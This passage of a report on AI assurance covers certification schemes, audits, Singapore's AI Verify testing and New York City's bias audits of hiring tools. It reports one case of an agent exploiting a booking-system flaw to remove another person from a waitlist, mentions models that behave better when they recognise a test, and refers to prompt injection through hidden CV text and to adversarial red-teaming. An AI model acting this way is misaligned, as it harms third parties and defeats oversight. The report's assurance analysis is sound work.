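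Quarterly retesting reduces how long a test result can be out of date, but doesn't eliminate the problem. Many agents run on a model from another company. If that company replaced the model in February, after a January test, the agent could run for two months on a model that no outsider had examined it with. Quarterly updates to the requirements also make certificates harder to compare, since agents certified in January and October may have met different requirements.

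Vendors claim more for these certificates than the tests justify. Fieldguide (2026) announced that its certification, which Schellman carried out, "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding accounting work. The evidence from such an assessment supports only the claim that particular agents met a particular version of the requirements when Schellman tested them. An accounting firm that relied on the broader claim might check the agents' output less carefully, and would then be worse off than without the certificate.

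### The link to insurance

Insurance gives AIUC a reason to care whether its standard works. An insurer that covers badly designed agents can expect to pay more claims, whereas an ordinary certifier usually keeps its fee whatever happens afterwards. Claims could also provide a record of which safeguards failed in practice and how much the failures cost, which AI testing badly lacks.

The incentive depends on who bears the losses. A firm that arranges policies and passes most of the risk to other insurers could earn more from selling many certificates than from refusing some. Insurance also pays out only when somebody claims. A customer whose files are leaked by an agent knows whom to sue, but a wrongly rejected applicant is unlikely to claim, so the insurer would have little financial reason to demand a test for unfair treatment.

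### Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

Combining a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 tests makes sense because each covers a weakness in the other. Testing the hiring agent is of little use if any engineer at the company can change it afterwards without a record, and a SOC 2 examination can cover the controls that prevent this. The AIUC-1 tests could reveal whether the agent obeys hidden text in a CV, which good change records wouldn't show.

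| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How an organisation manages its work on AI | Controls over information systems during a period | An agent's safeguards, and its responses to tests |
| What the customer receives | A certificate valid for three years | An accountant's opinion and a detailed report | A certificate valid for one year |
| Evidence about the agent's behaviour | Indirect | Very little | Direct, for the cases tested |
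| Who oversees the assessor | A national accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | The AICPA and state licensing boards | AIUC |

"Business risk" describes the result more accurately than "comprehensive", because both parts mainly cover a corporate customer's concerns about leaks, breakdowns and attacks. Unfair treatment of applicants is a business risk for an employer only to the extent that the employer expects to be caught.

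### Who vouches for the certifier

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, and any firm can print a certificate that mentions ISO/IEC 42001, so buyers depend on accreditation. National bodies such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom assess certifiers, watch some of their audits and can withdraw their accreditation. A certifier may not sell advice on management systems, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its clients still pay its fees.

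Accreditation for AI is new. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received its own in May 2025. The first recipient was Schellman. Both firms were accredited before the final version of ISO/IEC 42006 set out what certifiers must know about AI. That doesn't make the early certificates worthless, but a buyer should ask whether the certifier has since moved to the new rules.

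AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor. AIUC both writes the standard and accredits the firms that audit against it, so calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority, as the security writer Zeltser points out. *AIUC-1*, from the software-quality site arc42, cautions that the scheme is a commercial initiative of one small company. AIUC appears to approve auditors in stages, since Sensiba first held provisional accreditation and announced full accreditation in a press release on 4 November 2026 (Sensiba, 2026), but no other organisation reviews whether AIUC's approvals are too generous.

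Some of the other organizations associated with the scheme offer it less independent support than they seem to. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, helped to develop AIUC-1 and in June 2026 added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry of security assessments. KPMG's American firm obtained a certificate for one of its own AI products and joined the consortium, which by then had more than 250 corporate security leaders. AIUC's co-founder said the certification could lead to "a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG began auditing other companies' agents, AIUC would have to judge the competence of a firm that was also its customer, its adviser and a source of new business.

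A large consortium has advantages. Security chiefs at big companies buy agents as well as sell them, so they have good reason to want tests that catch leaks and intrusions, but less reason to press for tests that protect job applicants.

### Reports without an examination

An accredited certifier or a licensed accountant can still fail to do the work. The most discussed recent allegations concern Delve, an American start-up that sold software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents. *Delve*, an anonymous online post (DeepDelver, 2026), alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms approved without a proper check. According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, the company disputes this and attributes the similarity of its customers' reports to standard industry templates. Several customers said they were moving to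 competitors.

The allegations are unproven, and customers may leave a supplier to protect their own reputations without knowing whether it did anything wrong. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis for security managers, points out that if the allegations are accurate, much of the harm could fall on the companies that relied on the documents. A company that promised its own customers a genuine SOC 2 report would have unknowingly broken that promise.

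A case from financial auditing is better established. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* describes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) action against the audit firm BF Borgers. In May 2024 the SEC found that the firm had deliberately failed to follow auditing standards in work that supported more than 1,500 company filings. Staff had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates. The firm and its owner paid a total of $14 million, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it.

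The BF Borgers case shows that a licence and a detailed rulebook don't guarantee that anybody examined anything. The regulator caught the firm because it could demand the working papers, which a customer with a PDF of a SOC 2 report cannot do. BF Borgers did not issue reports on AI, so the case can't show how common sham AI certificates are.

Accountants themselves are worried about how quickly some SOC reports are produced. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, reports that technology vendors' promises of "fast and easy" reports have raised doubts about credibility. The AICPA requires accounting firms that do this work to have other accountants review its quality, and the journal has announced guidance to help those reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 engagements. Peer review can catch superficial work after a report is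 issued, but it examines only a sample of a firm's engagements and may miss the one a buyer is relying on.

### Certifying the assessors

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and described the quality of what they sell as unclear. It compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assessors generally, and deliberately excluded the certification of AI products.

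One option was to certify an assessor's methods, such as its procedure for a bias audit. This would make services more consistent, but assessors often combine methods to suit the client, and a certified method is slow to change. The roadmap also warned that certification could imply a consensus on best practice that doesn't exist. Cost was another objection. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms had decided it was too expensive.

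The government also considered accrediting assessment firms. UKAS was running a pilot for certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001, but the roadmap found too few standards for accreditation to improve quality much in the near term. It suggested that firms could meanwhile obtain accredited certificates for their own management systems. A buyer would then have evidence that both the assessor and the seller follow an orderly process, but the tool itself might still be untested.

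In its roadmap, the government preferred professionalisation, which means setting standards for individual assessors through training, a code of ethics and eventually certification or registration. It judged that a regulated profession would be premature. A consortium would write a voluntary code and a list of skills in its first year. AI auditing might then be the first specialism to get its own certificate, since it is more mature than other kinds of assessment. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new methods and asked the consortium to work out what information assessors need, because clients often refuse to share data or model details.

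This order of priorities is sensible because a trained person, unlike a certified procedure, can adapt when methods change. But without access to the model, even a qualified assessor can only read documents. The BF Borgers case suggests that a professional licence is most useful when somebody can inspect the holder's work and revoke the licence, and a voluntary code provides neither power.

For *Going pro?* (2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 practitioners and experts in AI assessment. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should certify them. Some welcomed standards for making the work more consistent, while others found that standards narrowed both the assessment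 and its results. Groves and colleagues concluded that certifying assessors is "not a silver bullet" and recommended separate tracks, so that someone who assesses lending software doesn't have to qualify in social media. Fifteen interviews can't establish how common each view is, but they suggest that a single examination for all AI assessors would be a mistake.

Groves and colleagues define independence more strictly than the ISO/IEC vocabulary does. They call an assessor a third party only if it has no contract with the company it assesses, and a second party if it does. By that definition, a certifier that the hiring-tool company pays is a second party, however strict its accreditation. They admit that the distinction is often unclear in practice. Payment is a bigger problem when assessors work for developers of the most capable models, because there are few such clients and each one matters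 a great deal to the assessor.

### The case for process certificates

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly say that critics expect something it was not designed to provide. Every certified organisation has to answer the same questions, and certifiers in different countries follow the same audit rules. An employer choosing among five sellers can ask each for its statement of applicability and impact assessment and compare them. Five private test reports, each using its own data and measure of fairness, might not be comparable.

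A management system can also handle change better than a test can. If the seller releases a new version every fortnight, a laboratory's report on version 3.2 is soon out of date. A rule that every version must pass a bias test before release continues to apply, and an auditor can sample the releases to check whether staff follow it. For fast-changing software, that may protect applicants better than a single excellent test each year.

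The records that a management system produces may matter most. A company with a working system has dated risk assessments, test results, complaints and the names of the people who approved each decision, and an authority or a court can ask for them years later. If the company knew in March that its tool was rejecting older applicants and released it anyway in April, the records will probably contain the proof. A company without a management system might never have written it down.

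Comparability is the weakest part of this defence. Two sellers can complete the same form and hold the same certificate while accepting very different amounts of risk, with one setting its limit at a ratio of 0.70 and the other at 0.95. The certificate is much more useful if the employer also asks for three things that a seller with a working system can find in its files in an afternoon: the limits, the latest results against them, and the last time a bad result stopped a release.

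## Singapore's AI Verify: process checks, published results and no guarantee

AI Verify is Singapore's voluntary scheme for testing AI. A company completes a checklist about how it manages an AI system, runs technical tests if the software supports that kind of system, and receives a report to show to customers. The report is neither a certificate nor an auditor's opinion, and the government said at the launch that it does not guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. Since 2025 Singapore has also brought in outside firms to test working applications. This yields stronger evidence, but the public seldom sees the firms' findings.

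### The disclaimer

AI Verify was developed by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which leads Singapore's work on the digital economy, and the Personal Data Protection Commission. They launched a pilot version in May 2022. According to their joint press release, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (Ministry of Communications and Information, 2022), developers and owners test their own systems. AI Verify only validates what developers claim about their systems and does not set ethical standards. The release also states that the government does not guarantee that a tested system "will be free from risks or biases or is completely safe".

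If the seller of a hiring tool tests it with the government's free AI Verify software, that is still first-party testing, so "validates" is too strong a word for it. The software helps because the seller can't quietly invent its own formula for measuring bias. But nobody outside the company confirms that the seller tested the version it sells, or that the job applications used in the test resembled real ones.

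AI Verify's lack of standards also distinguishes it from an accountant's engagement. The accountants in the earlier example needed a pass mark, a ratio of 0.80, to reach a conclusion. A brochure for the software, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, states that there is "no pass or fail", so readers have to decide for themselves whether a result is good enough.

IMDA made the software open source in June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now manages the scheme and extended the checklist to generative AI in May 2025.

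### Principles, outcomes, processes and evidence

The checklist gives one or more outcomes for each of its 11 principles, processes that should achieve each outcome, and evidence that would show the company carried out each process. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that people have the information they need about an AI system. One process for achieving it is to tell them that the company uses AI, and the evidence is a copy of the message.

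The number of checks has grown. The older figures below come from AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, a guide to the original software, and the newer ones from the website version of the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

| Principle | Main concern | Original checks | Current website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Informing the people affected | 8 | 15 |
| Explainability | Knowing which factors led to a result | 1 | 1 |
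| Reproducibility | Tracing results and getting them again | 15 | 10 |
| Safety | Finding and reducing harm | 9 | 17 |
| Security | Keeping intruders out | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | Coping with attacks and odd inputs | 7 | 10 |
| Fairness | Avoiding unintended discrimination | 10 | 6 |
| Data governance | Managing the quality and origin of data | 4 | 4 |
| Accountability | Giving people clear responsibilities | 8 | 14 |
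| Human agency and oversight | Letting people supervise and step in | 8 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Benefiting society and the environment | 1 | 6 |
| Total | | 85 | 106 |

The fall in fairness checks is probably less worrying than it looks, because the website's list appears to cover only generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's PDF version, which also covers older kinds of AI, has 11 fairness checks.

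A company answers each check with Yes, No or Not Applicable. Yes means that it has implemented the process and has documents to prove it. The company can explain any answer, and it should give reasons for answering No or Not Applicable. The software will produce a report without those reasons, and the foundation's own sample report twice includes the line "The company did not provide any reason."

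Adding up the Yes answers doesn't produce a meaningful score. A company that answered Yes to all 14 security checks and No to all six fairness checks would have more Yes answers than a company that did the reverse. An employer concerned about discrimination would learn more from the fairness pages than from the total.

### Two checks in the sample report

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers a fictional firm, ABC Company, and its model for predicting which loan applicants will default. ABC answered Yes to 32 of the 85 checks, No to 29 and Not Applicable to 24.

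Fairness check 7.4.1 requires the company to identify "sensitive features", such as gender, race and religion, and to work out which groups are privileged or unprivileged. The evidence is a document that records this work. At a real company, an employee would look for a policy that lists these features, tick Yes and describe the policy in the box. ABC's entry contains Yes, the words "Internal documentation" and a placeholder for the description.

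The next check, 7.4.2, covers whether the company consulted affected communities, such as elderly or disabled people, about what fairness should mean. ABC answered No. Both checks belong to the same criterion, so the summary at the front of the report lists that criterion as not fully implemented. Only the annex shows that ABC wrote its own list of sensitive features without consulting those communities.

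Safety check 4.1.1 requires an "assessment of materiality", which examines how seriously the system could affect people. The company must submit it to those accountable for the system, such as an AI governance committee. The assessment covers eight matters where they apply, including the probability and severity of harm and the extent of human involvement. ABC again answered Yes, with the same placeholder. The check concerns whether ABC carried out the assessment, so Yes would be just as correct if the assessment had found that severe harm was likely.

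ABC did all of this checking itself, and the report includes its answers but not the supporting documents. The foundation recognises only unmodified reports from its own software as AI Verify reports. This rule stops a company from deleting unfavourable answers afterwards, but it doesn't stop the company from entering false ones.

The foundation lists external auditors among the checklist's intended users. A Yes from an auditor who had read the policy would be much stronger evidence than a Yes from the policy's author, so a buyer should find out who filled in the form before reading the answers.

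### Technical tests for older kinds of model

The original software also tests three of the principles directly: explainability, robustness and fairness. It works on models that learn from labelled examples to sort cases into categories or predict a number. These include many credit models and could include the hiring tool. The company supplies the model and the test data.

On the sample's summary page, the line "Tests successfully run" is followed by "3 / 3". A hurried reader might take this to mean that the model passed three tests, but it means only that the software finished them. The detailed results are poor:

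- The explainability test ranked the features that most affected the model's predictions. Age, gender and race were among the eight it listed.
- The robustness test altered the data slightly to see whether the model would change its predictions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 26%.
- The fairness test compared error rates by gender. The gap in one measure, the false discovery rate, was four percentage points for one predicted outcome and one point for the other.

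The fairness gaps look small, but the model was only 50% accurate even on the original data. A lender could get the same accuracy on a yes-or-no prediction, and approve men and women at equal rates, by tossing a coin. The software does not interpret the three results together, so the reader has to.

The company chooses the fairness measure, and that choice can matter just as much, because different measures can give different but accurate results for the same tool. In the example at the start of this report, a hiring tool shortlisted 200 men and 200 women, and 150 of each could do the job well. The false discovery rate, the share of shortlisted applicants who could not, is 25% for both sexes, so the gap is zero. Among rejected applicants, the tool was wrong about 50 of 800 men and 150 of 800 women, a gap of 12.5 points. If the company measured a capable applicant's chance of being shortlisted,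 the gap would be 25 points.

The sample advises ABC to take no further action if it considers the gap negligible and acceptable. For generative AI, the company arranges tests with prompts that might draw out harmful answers. People such as the risk team, the system's owner and the product manager, who presumably wants to release the product, then decide whether the scores are acceptable.

### The 2025 pilot

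In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation began a pilot in which, unlike in the original scheme, outside specialists did the testing and examined what applications did rather than whether companies followed procedures. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI worked with 16 testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot, a hospital tool that summarises medical reports, and an assistant for investigating money laundering.

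The experiment focused on whole applications because most earlier work had tested the underlying models. A language model can do well in laboratory tests and still give a bank's customers wrong answers if the bank has connected it to outdated documents.

The deployers kept considerable control over the tests. Each defined its most important risks, and the testers examined some of them. Inaccuracy was a priority in at least 15 of the 17 applications and unfair bias in at least five. One of the five was MIND Interview's software for screening job candidates. Its tester, Fairly, compared selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined, the kind of calculation that New York City requires for such tools. The pilot's main report lists these measures but gives no results. IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the results of any test because they wanted to learn about methods.

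In 13 of the 17 cases, participants struggled to find or create suitable test data. Past records were scarce, confidential or unlabelled, so testers often invented test cases or used a language model to generate them. Limits on access to the application or on its speed hampered testing in five cases. Some applications also complicated testing by giving different answers to the same question. Participants spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left for testing. Most used a few hundred test cases, though two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

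Even the measures could be ambiguous. Testers often score "faithfulness" by comparing an application's answer with the documents it was given. Some versions require the documents to support the answer, while others require only that the documents don't contradict it. Suppose an AI assistant summarises a CV that doesn't mention languages and adds that the applicant speaks French. The summary fails the first version and passes the second. A buyer who sees "98% faithful" needs to know which version the tester used.

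Because people are slow and expensive, 14 testers used language models as judges to mark the answers. A judge's marks depend heavily on how the tester words its instructions, and it is hard to explain a given mark. The accounting firm PwC, one of the testers, warned that a judge might be biased if it came from the same model family as the application, though PwC had not observed this in its own assessments. Most testers had people check a sample of the judge's marks.

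At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve relied less on an AI judge by checking the application's intermediate steps. The application extracted facts from patients' reports and then recommended follow-up care. Softserve compared the extracted facts with a doctor's version, then used ordinary code to work out which recommendation the medical guideline implied. This takes more work than scoring the final summary, but it can show where a mistake began. It also suits cases where one fact can outweigh the rest. The foundation points out that a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps might be worthless, however well it covered everything else.

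### What a clean test shows

When an application makes no mistakes in a test, a buyer needs to know how often it might still fail in use. If each answer has a probability *p* of being a failure, the chance of *n* good answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

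For 300 prompts, the bound is about 1%, or roughly 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations. An application with a 0.5% failure rate would have about a 22% chance of passing the test, and would then produce about 500 failures in 100,000 conversations.

| Prompts tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 9,500 |
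| 100 | 3% | About 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same answers, and a buyer can do it without a calculator. The bound is a limit, not an estimate, so after a clean test of 300 prompts the true number of failures might be 1,000, ten or none, and the test can't distinguish between them. The formula means only that an application with a failure rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%, because that would also depend on how reliable the application seemed beforehand.

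Having a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of responses takes about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI put the number at approximately 10,000, but that many prompts have only about a 63% chance of revealing such a failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The higher number strengthens Mohiuddin's broader point that brute-force testing quickly becomes impractical.

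How much a failure rate matters depends on the type of failure. Clumsy wording in 1% of answers would be a minor problem, but a hospital could hardly accept wrong drug doses in 1% of them. Measuring bias requires comparing groups instead of counting failures, because no single answer can reveal an unequal selection rate.

### When the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what real users will type. Testers rarely have such a sample. If one in 100 conversations with a hospital chatbot is about drug doses, and the chatbot gets a fifth of those wrong, it will make 200 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 conversations. A tester who wrote no prompts about doses could run 30,000 others without finding any of these mistakes.

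Adversarial testing, which uses prompts designed to make a system misbehave, is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will meet them. The testing firm PRISM Eval made thousands of such attempts on Changi Airport's chatbot. If 10% of them had succeeded, that would not have meant that the chatbot misbehaved with 10% of travellers, because most travellers ask ordinary questions, such as how to find their gate. A clean result also doesn't show that real attacks will fail, because an attacker can read about the methods that failed and invent another.

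The prompts must also be independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 questions and has a language model reword each one ten times. If the application tends to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the 300 prompts contain little more information than the original 30. The bound is then closer to 9.5% than to 1%.

The judge's mistakes also loosen the bound. If an AI judge catches only half of the failures, the true failure rate could still be about 2% after 300 prompts with no recorded failures.

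Rerunning the same prompts after fixing failures is common and sensible, but it can also make the calculation unreliable. Suppose a tester finds eight failures in 300 prompts, the developer fixes them, and the tester runs the same prompts again without a failure. The application has improved, but the developer has adjusted it to those prompts, so the second result is a poor guide to how it will handle others, and the tester would need a fresh set. Some of the newest models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

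Testing 300 prompts is still useful. If an application fails 5% of the time, a representative test of that size is almost certain to reveal the problem. Small tests can expose bad products but are weak evidence that a product is very safe, so the report should state how the tester chose the prompts, how many there were and who marked the answers.

### The sandbox and the starter kits

By July 2025 IMDA and the foundation had turned the pilot into a continuing programme, described in *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). The programme introduces companies to testing firms and may pay part of the cost. Participants must publish an outline of their methods, including how they decided what counted as a good or bad result, but the results stay confidential between the company and its tester. Regulators may observe unless the company excludes them, but they are not expected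 to offer any regulatory certainty.

AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reported a total of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, apparently including the pilot's 17. The newer ones included an AI agent for recruitment, a job-matching feature on the website Jobstreet, and MangaChat, a chatbot that gives children and young people early emotional support.

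Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to take part, and other developers can learn from the published methods. But the programme offers very little to the people who use these products. Parents can find out that a firm called AIDX tested MangaChat, but they can't learn from the programme how often the chatbot answered a distressed child badly.

The pilot also led to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines for applications built on large language models. The 2025 draft covered invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The kit now also covers bias in decisions, which matters most for products such as the hiring tool. Singapore's AI Safety Institute adapted the kit in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*. The institute advises testers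 to decide how much testing a system needs and what thresholds it should meet, and notes that failures such as inaccurate answers and leaks can come from routine use as well as from attacks.

IMDA announced a second kit, for AI agents, on 14 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the kit has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the agent's logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers examine everything the agent did during a task as well as the final result.

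*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a case that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, mentioned at the launch. Somebody in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success. Testers using the new kit also check which tools and information an agent used and whether it kept within its permissions.

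### Accrediting the testers

At the same event, Ng named the first five firms in a new accreditation scheme for testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot. The foundation assesses a firm's technical methods, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation lasts a year. Ng said it covers only the kinds of testing in which the firm has shown competence.

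AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* repeats the 2022 disclaimer in a new form, stating that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that the systems a firm tests are completely safe. A tester's assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time and doesn't extend to later changes. The buyer of the AI system is still responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

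The arrangement resembles that of AIUC-1, whose owner also approves the firms that use its standard, but the foundation has less to gain from each approval because it charges no fees and doesn't insure the products. But it wants Singapore's testing industry to grow, and it requires applicants to commit to doing business there. With only five firms in the scheme, the foundation might also hesitate to remove one.

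Accredited firms may still test in quite different ways. Participants in the pilot wanted two testers to reach the same result on the same system. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would set common methods for testing generative AI so that results are easier to reproduce and compare. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the standard concentrates on benchmarking (giving systems a fixed set of tasks and scoring the answers) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make them fail). Common methods would let an employer compare two hiring tools properly, but the employer would still have to decide how many failures to accept.

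### Do self-completed checklists deserve credit?

A critic could argue that AI Verify gives companies credibility they haven't earned. The name suggests that a system has been verified, and the launch statement described it as an "objective and verifiable" way to demonstrate responsible AI. Yet the company decides which checks apply, answers them, keeps the evidence and chooses the measure of fairness. The disclaimer is easy to find in a government press release, but a seller might mention in a brochure only that the tool has "completed AI Verify". Because the scheme is voluntary, careless companies can also stay out of it, and participants that get bad results can choose not to publish their reports.

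The testing firm Resaro promotes a commercial alternative that comes closer to a verdict than AI Verify does, an index that rates AI products on a five-level scale for each aspect of quality. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes the index as understandable to non-technical decision-makers. Resaro sells testing, so it has a financial interest in the index. A grade would help a busy buyer, but somebody would have to set the boundaries between levels, and AI Verify's designers chose not to make that judgement.

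AI Verify also has practical advantages. The software is free and open source, so a small company can use it without paying an auditor, and an expert can inspect the formulas. A buyer with access to the model and the data could rerun the technical tests. The checklist corresponds to other frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, so the work is still useful if the company later seeks a certificate. Many companies may also discover, while completing the fairness section, that they have never chosen a fairness measure, which is useful to learn even if nobody outside the company believes the report.

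The format also includes more information about failures than most certificates, which normally record only success. ABC's report has 29 "No" answers and a page for each principle explaining the risks of leaving the gaps open. An employer who got a report like that from the hiring tool's seller would know what to ask about next.

This defence depends on companies showing their reports to people, and there is little evidence of how often they do. More than four years after the launch, the foundation's web page on the scheme, another version of AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, still uses a downloadable dummy report on a fictional company to illustrate the scheme's candour. The foundation invites companies to send in their experiences, but the page lists no completed reports and gives no count of them. Companies may well be sharing reports privately, since the launch statement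 said the reports were for developers, managers and business partners.

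## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City to publish figures on how their automated hiring tools treat applicants of different sexes and races. An independent auditor must calculate the figures every year using the city's formula, so a seller can't pick the fairness measure that suits its tool, as it can with AI Verify. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool shortlists women a third as often as men can comply by posting that result, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

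### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out the detailed requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). They apply to software that makes predictions about candidates or sorts them into groups, if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or how much weight each one gets. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), an interview study with 17 auditors and other experts, points out that a model is exempt if a person set its weights by hand, even if that person intended to discriminate.

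Coverage also depends on how an employer uses the software. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose three employers buy the same hiring tool. The first interviews only the applicants with the highest scores. The second gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between experience and a written test. Both need an audit. The third gives the score, experience and the written test equal weight, so it doesn't need one, though the tool may be just as biased.

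The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the companies that sell the tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the city has power over employers in its area but not over software companies based elsewhere. An employer may therefore have to obtain an audit of a model that it didn't build and can't inspect.

### Auditors and published results

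The auditor must be capable of impartial judgement and must never have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit it may not have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material financial interest in either. The city requires no licence or qualification. It also doesn't require a gap between selling a client other services and auditing it, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires 12 months. Groves and colleagues report that some employers did early audits in-house and argued that another department of the same company was independent, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on employment relationships.

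Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, each category's rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and must keep the summary and that date online for six months after it stops using the tool. It may not use a tool whose latest audit is more than a year old.

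Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out", which overstates the rule. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process "if available", but the rule does not require employers to offer one, so an applicant who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

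### The impact ratio

If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor first works out each category's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a category that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then compares each category's rate with the highest category's rate.

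Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the hiring tool selects 200 of the men and 160 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 32%. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives a ratio of 1.00 for men and 0.80 for women.

The categories come from a form that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that deals with discrimination at work. The form has two categories for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for their combinations, so a complete audit can contain 23 ratios. The combinations are useful because a tool could treat women and Black applicants roughly evenly overall and still reject Black women far too often.

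The accountants' pass mark of 0.80 in the earlier example and New York City's formula both come from federal guidelines, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The city adopted the formula but not the threshold. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 published audits, notes that the EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

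### How uncertain the ratio is

As a description of last year's applicants, 0.80 is exact. An employer who wants to know how the tool tends to treat women has to regard those applicants as a sample, and chance affects any sample. If the tool selects *a* of *m* women and *b* of *n* men, a standard approximation for the 95% interval around the ratio *R* is:

*R* × e^(±1.96*s*), where *s* = √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*)

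For the hiring tool, *s* is √(1/160 − 1/500 + 1/200 − 1/500), or about 0.085, and the interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.95. Across repeated samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio.

| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 25 | 200 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.45 to 1.43 |
| 160 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
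| 1,600 of 5,000 | 2,000 of 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

With 25 women, the result is compatible with a tool that selects women less than half as often as men, and also with one that favours them. With 500, the tool probably selects women less often, but nobody could tell from the data whether the true ratio is above or below four-fifths. The city doesn't require intervals, but readers can calculate them from the numbers of applicants, which the summary must include.

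The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must still explain the omission and report the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. A percentage is an odd test, because precision depends mainly on the number of people in the category. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly good estimate.

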